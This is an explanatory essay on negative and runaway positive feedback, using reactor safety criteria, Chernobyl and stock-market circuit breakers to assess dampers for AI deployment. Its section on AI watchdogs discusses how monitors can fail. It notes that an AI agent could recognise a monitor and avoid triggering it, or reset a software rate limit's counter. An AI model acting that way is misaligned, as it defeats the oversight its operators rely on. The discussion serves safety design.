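# Negative feedback and runaway positive feedback loops in AI deployment

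## Feedback loops and the engineering rule that systems should correct themselves

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change comes back to affect the thing that changed. In negative feedback, the returning effect opposes the original change. When a person overheats, for example, they sweat, and the evaporating sweat lowers their body temperature. In positive feedback, the returning effect adds to the original change. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until within a second or so the hum becomes a howl. Safety engineers have long preferred machines in which a disturbance triggers its own correction over machines that amplify it.

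AI systems enter such loops once people deploy them. A trading program reacts to prices that its own orders have just moved. A recommender system, which predicts what each user will respond to and chooses what to show them, learns from clicks on things it chose earlier. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and they use AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. Whether any of these loops can get out of control, and what would stop it, depends on a few properties that all feedback loops share. Engineers worked out these properties on boilers, amplifiers and reactors.

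### What "positive" and "negative" mean

"Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of feedback, not whether it is desirable. Interest left in a savings account earns more interest, which is positive feedback that savers welcome. Negative feedback can be unwelcome. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, a paper on the ethics of engineering, points out that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. This change in behaviour cancelled part of the safety improvement.

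Newspapers often call any harmful spiral a "negative feedback loop", which reverses the engineering usage. A reader who takes "negative" to mean "bad" will understand the safety engineers' rule as the opposite of what it means. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) used the term this way for the sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, in which a selling program reacted to heavier trading by selling faster. Engineers would call this positive feedback, however bad the result, because selling led to more selling.

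### Loop gain

Direction alone does not settle whether a loop is dangerous. The size of the returning effect matters at least as much, and engineers express it as loop gain: the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the change that set out. Call it G. In the simplest model, every round multiplies the deviation from normal by the same number:

next deviation = G × present deviation

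Four values of G, each starting from a single deviation of 1, cover the main kinds of behaviour.

| G | Deviation, round by round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | Positive feedback that fades |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 | Growth that doubles about every 3.8 rounds |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06 | Correction with shrinking overshoots |
| −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 | Swings that grow |

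At G = 0.8 a single knock dies away, although every round returns a change in the same direction as the knock. A lasting push has a larger effect. If something outside the loop adds 1 unit in every round, the deviation runs 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and approaches 5, because the contributions form the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, whose sum is 1/(1 − 0.8). The loop therefore multiplies the push by five. The multiple would be 10 at G = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A loop with a gain just under 1 is stable but sensitive, since a drift in G too small for an operator to notice can double the effect of a lasting push.

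At G = 1.2 there is no such ceiling. The deviation doubles about every 3.8 rounds and passes a thousand times its original size after 38. This growth is called runaway. It happens when positive feedback has a loop gain above 1, and it continues until a limit or an intervention stops it. Some limit always exists: a fire runs out of fuel, an amplifier reaches full volume, or a market runs out of buyers. But the limit may be far past the point where harm begins.

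Writers on the subject often overlook loop gains between 0 and 1. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describes a positive feedback loop as one that amplifies the initial change so that the system keeps escalating "unchecked". In his example, warming shrinks the ice cover, the exposed surface reflects less sunlight, and the extra heat melts more ice. This loop does amplify present warming, but it does not run away by itself, because a warmer planet also radiates more heat into space.

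Positive feedback does not always run away. Evidence that an AI system reinforces its own effects shows that the loop gain, G, is above 0, but whether G is above 1 is usually harder to establish. If G is below 1, a bias may settle at, say, five times the size of its cause, whereas if G is above 1, the bias grows until something breaks. A fivefold bias may still be serious, but weakening its cause will shrink it in proportion. A loop with a gain above 1 needs a different remedy because it keeps growing even after the original cause is gone.

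Negative feedback can also destabilize a system if it is too strong, so advice to add it is incomplete unless it specifies how much. When G is −0.5, each round produces an opposing change half the size of the deviation, and the system settles. A constant push of 1 unit per round then leads to a deviation of only two thirds of a unit. When G is below −1, each correction is larger than the error, so the system overshoots by more each round, even though the feedback is negative the whole time.

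Hendrycks describes machine-learning software for ranking advertisements in which misjudging a single quantity could cause either self-reinforcement or endless over-correction. The software learns relevance from clicks, but an advertisement at the top of the list attracts more clicks just by being there. If the software underestimates that advantage, it counts the extra clicks as relevance and may keep a mediocre advertisement in first place indefinitely. If it overestimates the advantage, the top advertisement gets fewer clicks than predicted and loses its place, and so does its successor, until the order is close to random.

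### Why late correction makes things worse

A correction of the right size can still fail if it rests on old information. Suppose that a deviation stays where it is until something removes it, and that at each step a controller subtracts k times its reading of the deviation. With a fresh reading, each step leaves 1 − k of the deviation behind, so this is the earlier model with 1 − k in the place of G. Any k between 0 and 2 brings the deviation down, and k = 1 removes all of it in one step. Now let the reading be τ steps old:

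next deviation = present deviation − k × (deviation τ steps ago)

The loop is stable only for k below 2 cos(πτ/(2τ + 1)), so the range of safe settings shrinks quickly as the delay τ grows. The threshold is 2 when τ = 0, 1 when τ = 1, 0.618 when τ = 2, and about 0.15 at a delay of ten steps.

For example, k = 1 is the ideal correction when readings are fresh. With readings one step old, a deviation that starts at 1 runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating. With readings two steps old, it runs 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the peaks keep growing. Only the age of the readings differs between the three cases. The same effect occurs in an unfamiliar shower, where hot water takes several seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head and an impatient bather ends up alternating between scalding and freezing.

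A controller that works from old readings must correct gently, and therefore slowly. Slow correction may be tolerable against a steady disturbance, but a deviation that grows by itself gets bigger in the meantime.

### Inherent feedback, rate limits and circuit breakers

Engineers use the term "damper" for anything that lowers a feedback loop's gain, slows the loop or breaks it. The three kinds of damper that matter most for AI depend on different conditions to work.

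Inherent feedback is correction that follows from how a system is built and needs no detector or decision. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture slides for an MIT course on system safety, gives the example of the fusible plug in a steam boiler. If the water falls below a certain level and the heat becomes excessive, the exposed plug melts and steam escapes through the hole, which lowers the pressure before the boiler can explode.

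A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. It can make a deviation grow linearly instead of exponentially, but it does not reduce the deviation. Suppose the loop with G = 1.2 starts at 1, and the deviation may rise by at most 1 unit per round. The cap first takes effect in the tenth round, and from then on the deviation rises by 1 unit each round. By round 30 it is about 26, compared with 237 without the cap. This gives the people in charge more time to correct the problem by other means.

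A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It leaves the loop gain unchanged until then, when it cuts the loop. In the same example, a breaker set at 10 trips in round 13. This works well only if the breaker measures the right quantity, has a sensible threshold and uses a sensor that still works when it is needed.

Leveson's slides divide safeguards into passive and active, which explains why these three dampers deserve different amounts of trust. Passive safeguards rely on physical principles, keep a system safe just by being there, and fail into safe states. Active safeguards are less reliable because they require someone or something to detect a hazard and then correct it. However, passive safeguards restrict the designer more and are sometimes impossible to build.

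By that test, inherent feedback is passive and a circuit breaker is active. A rate limit falls between them. It doesn't have to detect danger, because it applies all the time. In software, however, it consists of a counter and a rule. A program with enough access to its environment can reset the counter or find a channel the rule doesn't cover, whereas a fusible plug has no software settings to change.

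Designers can give an active safeguard some of the advantages of a passive one by making it fail safely. Air pressure holds some brakes in the "off" position, for example, so they engage if the air line breaks. Leveson's software counterpart is the watchdog timer, which a running system must keep restarting. If the system hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a protective action, without the system having to report its own failure.

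If designers cannot make a system fail into a safe state or move passively into one, Leveson concludes that its hazard detectors must be of "ultra-high reliability". In the design shown in the slides, a sensor checks for the hazard, a second subsystem tests the sensor by simulating the hazard without masking a real one, and a third detects any interruption in the tests. Leveson notes that these additions again increase complexity and reduce the chance that the protection will work when needed.

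### The rule as law, and a reactor that broke it

In nuclear power, the preference for self-correction has legal force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors under rules that include the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 11 covers reactivity, which is positive when a chain reaction is growing and negative when it is dying down. It requires reactors to be designed so that, in the power operating range, the net effect of their prompt inherent feedback "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity".

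In the usual American design, physics provides that feedback without any instruments. Water in the core cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium. If power jumps, the water heats up and becomes less dense or boils, so it slows fewer neutrons and the chain reaction weakens. Hotter fuel also captures more neutrons without splitting.

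Criterion 11 applies to the reactor core and its coolant systems, whose physics must counteract a rapid rise in reactivity without relying on control equipment. Criterion 12, which covers power oscillations (the growing swings in the earlier table), also applies to the control and protection systems. Designers must either make damaging oscillations impossible or ensure that operators or equipment can "reliably and readily" detect and suppress them. This difference is sensible if oscillations take several cycles to build up and a rapid rise in reactivity leaves no time for anyone to act.

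Criterion 11 concerns only the net effect of the loops, so a core may contain some positive loops as long as negative ones outweigh them.

American law also requires reactors to have detector-based protection. Under criteria 20 to 25, the protection system must sense accident conditions and start the necessary equipment automatically. No single failure may disable it, and operators must be able to test it while the reactor runs. Its duplicate channels should, as far as practical, differ in design or principle of operation, so that one cause cannot disable all of them. The system must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or becomes disconnected. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in a shared part leaves adequate protection intact. Criterion 26 also requires two independent systems for controlling reactivity, built on different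 principles.

These criteria were in force in August 2026, during a wider overhaul of American reactor licensing. Power Magazine counted 17 measures in the package the NRC proposed that year, including changes to siting criteria, quality assurance and emergency preparedness.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a positive feedback loop. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, describes the design. Graphite slowed the neutrons, and the cooling water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing them. More power turned more of the water into steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up and produced still more power. Engineers call the effect of steam bubbles on reactivity the void coefficient, and at the time of the accident it was positive.

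Calculations made after the accident put the void coefficient, which measures the effect of steam, below zero for a fresh load of fuel and well above zero once the reactor had settled into routine refuelling, although the design documents gave it as negative. The designers allowed the plant to remove fixed neutron absorbers from the core as the fuel burned, which raised the coefficient, and withdrawing the control rods raised it further. In normal operation other effects still outweighed the steam effect, so the reactor's fast response to a rise in power stayed negative. On the night of the accident, the operators were preparing a turbine test at low power with almost all the rods out. In that state the steam effect outweighed the others, and the total response turned positive.

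A feedback loop's gain depends on the system's condition. Someone who measured Chernobyl's feedback on the right day would have got a reassuring and correct result that no longer held some months later.

Because the reactor's physics could amplify a rise in power, the plant depended on added protection, which had faults of its own. The emergency rods needed 18 seconds to travel from the top of the core to their full depth. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons, and a fully withdrawn rod left a column of water beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced that water, so an emergency shutdown could initially add reactivity at the bottom of the core. Operators could bypass automatic shutdowns with jumper wires. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still offered was about 50 metres from the control console and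 took 10 to 15 minutes to run through its measurements. The operators probably did not know the figure at the critical stage of the test.

The IAEA group wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Steam that formed as the coolant flow fell likely contributed, and inserting the rods was probably decisive. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the rod defect in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and said changes would follow, but he made none. After 1986, engineers reduced the positive void coefficient, sped up the emergency rods, and put the bypass under a two-key system.

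Chernobyl is a strong case for building negative feedback into a system's design. It is at least as good a case for checking what a safeguard does in the first seconds after someone activates it, because the safeguard is part of the feedback loop and can amplify the change it is meant to damp.

### How the rule reached AI

Hansson's 2006 paper lists negative feedback as one of four design principles in general use across engineering. The others are inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of containing it; safety factors, such as building a bridge for twice its expected load; and multiple independent barriers. Hansson describes negative feedback as making a system shut itself down when a device fails or the operator loses control. His examples are the boiler's safety valve, the dead man's handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep, and automatic shutdown in reactors.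 Steam pressure lifts the valve directly, whereas a reactor's automatic shutdown depends on sensors and logic, so Leveson would class the valve as passive and the shutdown as active.

The principle took time to reach AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends seven design principles from safety-critical industries to people who build AI: redundancy, defence in depth, transparency, least privilege, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safes. Negative feedback is not on the list. Elsewhere, the paper cites feedback loops as one reason why it is a mistake to search for a single root cause of an accident.

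Loose coupling can partly compensate for a lack of self-correction, because it helps even when nothing detects the disturbance. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend it because components that depend less tightly on one another are less likely to produce a rapid cascade of failures and leave more time for readjustment. In terms of loop gain, each component passes on less of a disturbance, and does so later.

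Hendrycks's textbook (copyright 2025) has eight principles. It replaces loose coupling with negative feedback and antifragility, meaning that a system gets stronger by learning from its failures. On the book's website, *Safe Design Principles* omits loose coupling from the summary but still gives it as the answer to a review question about a driver who keeps a safe distance from the car in front. The same set of answers classes a household fuse as a fail-safe, although a wire that melts under too much current is also a damper that works by physics alone. The principles overlap, and the labels matter little. The loss of loose coupling is more unfortunate, because it came closest of the listed principles to reducing a loop's gain by construction.

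Hendrycks sums up the new principle as building in processes that "naturally down-regulate operations" when operators lose control, a wording close to Hansson's. He applies it to the fear that AI systems might become too powerful for people to control, arguing that any increase in an AI's power should lead to changes that reduce it. Monitoring tools, which he calls AI watchdogs, would track when a system is getting powerful or behaving hazardously. Their alarm would trigger a response, such as disconnecting the AI from the internet, resetting it to a previous version, or using other AIs trained to disempower it.

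### Would the watchdogs work?

"Naturally" is a generous word for this arrangement. A reactor that satisfies criterion 11 loses reactivity because its water has boiled, whether or not anyone is watching. An AI system under a watchdog loses nothing until the watchdog has recognised a problem and something has acted on the alarm. The proposal describes a circuit breaker, an active safeguard added to a system whose own loop gain stays as it was. (Hendrycks's picture of natural regulation, the sweating body, is not free of detectors either. Nerve cells sense the temperature, and people die of heatstroke when the regulation fails.)

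A reactor's instruments count neutrons, but nobody has an equivalent gauge for the power of an AI system, which might consist of money, passwords, running copies of itself or influence over the people who use it. A watchdog would have to infer power from these signs, and someone would have to decide in advance how much power is too much.

Another difficulty, Leveson warns, is that monitors are hard to make independent of the systems they check. A monitor usually needs access to the system's information and could corrupt it, and the same wrong assumption may have shaped the design of both. An AI monitor seems especially likely to share the mistakes of the AI model it checks if the same company trained both on much the same data.

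Elsewhere in the chapter, Hendrycks supposes, for illustration, that watchdogs catch misbehaving AIs nine times out of ten. If every round of a growing loop gave the watchdog an independent chance at those odds, only one case in a thousand would get past three rounds. If the misses come from a blind spot, a case that slips through the first round also slips through the next two, so one in ten gets past all three. With a loop gain of 1.2, the deviation has grown by 73% by then. The benefit of repeated checks comes almost entirely from their independence, which is why the reactor criteria call for duplicate channels that work on different principles.

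Another problem is that an AI agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions through software tools towards a goal, could in principle recognise a monitor and avoid setting it off. Reactor designers never had this problem, because neutrons do not behave differently when an instrument is counting them. Hendrycks is well aware of this possibility, and other parts of the textbook deal at length with deception and with AI systems that game their evaluators. But a monitor that a system can learn to satisfy is weakest against the most capable systems, which are the ones he proposes it for.

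The three responses have different weaknesses. Disconnection breaks the loop cleanly if the system is safe when off. According to Leveson's slides, any protection system requires a safe state and enough warning time between detection and damage. Switching off a chatbot does little harm, but switching off software that balances an electricity grid could do much more. Resetting a model to a previous version doesn't undo its past actions, such as payments and messages. If the conditions that fed the growth haven't changed either, the old version returns to a loop with the same gain. Setting other AIs against a powerful one adds a second feedback loop with its own strength and delay, and the delay equations apply to it too. The opposing AIs would also need considerable power, so someone would have to monitor them.

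The assessment should also include false alarms. Owners may be tempted to switch off a watchdog that often halts useful work, and Leveson observes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system when the plant is easier and faster to restart. A bypass can also be part of normal procedure, as with the jumper wires at Chernobyl.

Watchdogs are still a reasonable idea. Leveson accepts that passive protection is not always feasible, and nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the way boiling water lowers a reactor's reactivity by itself. The reactor criteria require both inherent feedback and detectors, and Hendrycks recommends several layers of defence rather than a watchdog alone. The nuclear criteria add a specification that his two-part sketch lacks. An AI watchdog built to criteria 20 to 25 would have no single point of failure, would be tested while the AI was running, and would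 share as little as possible with the system it guarded. The AI would also stop if the watchdog itself failed. One way to achieve this is to adapt the watchdog timer, so that the AI's access to outside tools soon expires unless the monitor keeps renewing it. A broken or disconnected monitor would then halt the AI.

The textbook also describes a passive version of its own first remedy, a few pages before it introduces the watchdogs. Hendrycks discusses least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires, and suggests that developers might avoid connecting AIs to the internet in the first place. A system that was never connected needs no detector or threshold to trigger its disconnection. It can also do much less, which is the loss of design freedom that Leveson associates with passive safeguards, and much of the commercial value of AI agents comes from the connections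 this measure would remove.

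## How stock exchanges stop runaway trading

Exchanges have been adding dampers to fast automated markets for decades, and they have second-by-second records of what happened when the dampers acted. Share markets also have built-in negative feedback. When a price falls for no good reason, the share becomes a bargain, and buyers push the price back up.

But bargain hunters need time to decide that a price is too low, and some selling happens faster. A stop-loss order, for example, is a standing instruction to sell if the price drops to a set level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause the next. Investors who bought with borrowed money may also have to sell as their holdings lose value. A fall can run away if this selling outpaces buying.

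### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the day. It was written by staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints their summary.

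The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled investors all day. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such percentage-of-volume programs are common, and Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* describes their purpose as trading without moving the price. The idea is that the market can absorb more contracts when trading volume is high. In an earlier sale, the company had combined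 manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold large positions for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly buying and reselling. The fund's program counted this trading as volume and so sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

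The 9% rule created positive feedback, but the feedback could hardly have run away by itself. If each contract the program sold led to *m* further trades within the minute, the program would sell 0.09 × (1 + *m*) extra contracts in the next minute. This number is the loop gain, and the feedback runs away only if it exceeds 1. With no resale the gain is only 0.09. To push it above 1, each contract sold would have had to cause more than about ten further trades. The regulators' summary does not give the actual number.

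In a second feedback loop, buyers withdrew as the price fell, so each further sale moved the price more. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings because they were passing the same contracts among themselves. Standing buy orders had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

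At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard is meant to stop chains of stop-loss orders. It paused trading if such a chain would have moved the E-mini price more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. An auction then set the reopening price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

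The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at nearly 6,700 a minute. The pause plausibly worked by giving slower buyers time to come back. It can't have worked by removing the fund as a seller, because the market recovered while the fund was selling more than twice as fast as before.

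Individual shares had a separate crisis at about the same time, and firms' own safeguards made it worse. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices when they resumed trading, and a significant number left the market.

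Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny, others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because they were at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices.

Each firm's circuit breaker limited that firm's losses, but together the breakers removed buyers the market needed and so strengthened the market's feedback loop. The CME pause stopped everyone at once and let them prepare new orders, whereas the firms stopped separately while others' sell orders kept arriving.

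The market-wide circuit breakers never tripped. They required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and by then it was after 2:30 p.m., when even a 10% fall did not trigger a halt, according to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues' *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011).

### The argument over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund company. It called the order a legitimate hedge and noted that the fund made less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest.

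That low share is compatible with the feedback the regulators described. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume accounts for only 4.5% of current sales if volume doubles from one minute to the next. The figure does confirm, though, that other people did most of the selling at the end.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account for that day and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency firms did not change how they traded when prices fell, so the crash did not require them to panic. The firms that normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, compared with an order for 75,000. As at Chernobyl, behaviour that had been harmless became dangerous when the state of the system changed.

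Other economists focus on the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally buy a security where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in its own market. According to an account of the research in INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash.

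In 2015 American prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but it is doubtful that his orders could have caused the crash.

A large sale in a thin market remains the most plausible trigger. The argument over who started the fall matters more for assigning blame than for designing a pause, because an exchange can pause trading without knowing who started it.

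### Market-wide halts and price bands

After the crash, regulators first introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The advisory committee found that a single mistaken trade could stop a share for the full five minutes even after buyers had returned, and that the pause did nothing to prevent the trade that triggered it. The committee recommended adding price bands, which block such trades in advance.

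American exchanges now combine these bands with halts for the whole market. The main thresholds are as follows.

| Damper | Quantity measured | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7% and 13% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day per level and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Same | 20% | No more trading that day |
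| Daytime price band, large companies and some funds | Distance from the average price over five minutes | 5% either way | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause may follow |
| Daytime price band, most other shares | Same | 10% either way | Same |

The percentages for price bands apply to shares that closed above $3 the day before. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

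The LULD Plan, the rulebook for "limit up-limit down" price bands, sets the band for a large company's share at 5% above and below a reference price, which is the share's average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $25.00, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. The reference price changes only if at least 30 seconds have passed and the new average differs from it by at least 1%. If the average falls to $24.80, a difference of 0.8%, the band doesn't change, but if it falls to $24.60, a difference of 1.6%, the band moves to $23.37 to $25.83.

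When the lowest offer to sell reaches the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue within the band, and the limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the offers at that price or the sellers cancel them. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The same procedure applies in reverse at the top of the band.

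Because the band follows the average, it works more like a rate limit than a fixed floor. A share can lose a fifth of its value over a morning, but not in a single trade. A price that is falling for good reason can still reach its new level.

Most limit states end quickly. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The other eight needed no pause, which is a clear advantage over the first version of the rule. However, these figures can't show how many of the price moves would have reversed without any band. Limit states rose 29% from the year before, and the committee, which represents the exchanges, saw no need to change the bands.

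Overnight trading will have looser protection. In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved price bands that generally extend 20% beyond the previous day's prices, with no automatic pause. They were due to take effect on 6 December 2026. An exchange can choose to halt trading in a share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC considers this a measured first step for hours with fewer buyers and sellers. However, the protection depends more on human judgement during the hours when a sudden gap in buying is most likely.

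### Limits on orders before they reach the exchange

Price bands and halts deal with the combined effect of everyone's orders. Three other dampers act on a single firm or program:

- An order throttle is a rate limit on messages, for example a maximum number of orders per second.
- A pre-trade limit checks each order before it leaves, and blocks it if its size, its price or the firm's total exposure is too large.
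- A kill function cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones.

European rules that took effect in 2018 require all three. They also limit repetition, which is useful for software that can act thousands of times on one mistake. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading program must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

In 2010, the US SEC adopted a rule that required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange and to enforce preset limits on credit and capital. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012.

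Knight had updated its order-routing software, but a technician missed one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that, on the missed server, switched on a program the firm had stopped using years before. That program split customers' orders into small pieces and sent them out. A counter had once stopped it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 without retesting the program. The program therefore kept sending pieces of orders that were already filled.

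According to the SEC's later case against Knight, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes, about 19,000 for each order. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The program kept trading because it received no signal to stop, which makes this a failure of negative feedback rather than a positive loop, in which earlier trades would have triggered new ones.

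Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. While looking for the fault, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old program too.

The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the limit. An enforced limit would have blocked further orders almost at once. If someone had pressed a kill switch after five minutes, Knight would already have lost about $50 million, assuming the average rate of loss.

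Exchanges could not easily catch the faulty orders. The single-share circuit breakers of the time did not start until 9:45 a.m., 15 minutes after the orders began, and they responded only to large price changes. An exchange that receives a valid order at an ordinary price has no obvious way to know that the customer's order has already been filled. The firm does know, so it should do the checking. Cancelling further orders does not reverse completed trades, and the firm still owes the money for them.

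A pre-trade limit wouldn't have prevented the flash crash in the same way. The mutual fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program sold them as instructed. The advisory committee therefore questioned whether programs for large orders should ever be able to sell far below the current price without a pause for human review.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced market-wide halts on the first trading day of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end it for the day.

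China's new circuit breaker was first triggered on 4 January, when the market reached the 5% threshold at about 1:13 p.m., which paused trading, according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, prices fell sharply again and reached the 7% threshold within minutes, which closed the market. On 7 January, the market closed 29 minutes after it opened, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The pause took up 15 of those minutes.

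China's regulator suspended the circuit breaker that day. The regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said that its negative effect had outweighed the positive (Lee and Shen, 2016, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*).

Many observers blamed the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold as traders try to trade before the halt. If the market is down 4% and trading will pause at 5%, an investor who may need cash has a reason to sell now. After the pause, the next threshold is only two percentage points away, and the investor risks being unable to sell until the next day.

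Because of the magnet effect, a circuit breaker can raise loop gain just below its threshold when people in the loop anticipate a halt. It leaves the gain unchanged until it trips only if they ignore the breaker.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the process mathematically. Investors in the model disagree about the prospects for shares, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. Nobody can adjust their holdings during a halt, so the optimists must sell shares to repay their loans before it starts. The pessimists have to buy those shares and will pay only what they think the shares are worth, so the price drops. Investors foresee this drop, so the price starts to fall before the market reaches the threshold for a halt.

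The model predicts that volatility rises steeply as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. It also predicts a surge in trading and a growing risk of a large fall. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that merely having a circuit breaker raised the chance that the price would reach the level that triggers it.

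In the 2024 paper, whether a halt is harmful depends on why people trade. If they trade mainly to share risk, for example by selling shares they can no longer afford to hold, a halt prevents useful trades. If they trade mainly on irrational beliefs, a halt can leave investors better off on the whole. Regulators would have to know which motive dominates, and the dominant motive may differ between two price falls of the same size.

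Studies of the Chinese halts disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* used intraday data and found no such effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustment. They linked the magnet effect to a shortage of buyers and unequal access to information.

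Two days of trading are too few to settle the matter, especially since poor economic data and a falling currency gave investors other reasons to sell. Setting the thresholds so close together was still poor design, because a market that had just fallen 5% could easily fall another two percentage points on a bad day, even if nobody was rushing to sell before the halt.

### The American halts of March 2020

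The COVID-19 sell-off seriously tested the United States' wider thresholds in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days that month, and each fall halted trading for 15 minutes. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times of the halts and describes what followed.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Change at close |
|---|---|---|---|
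| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Rose, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Fell, then rallied | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Unlike China's market, this one never reached the second threshold, which was six percentage points beyond the first, compared with two in China. Trading reopened in an orderly way after four halts, which is evidence that the mechanism works under stress.

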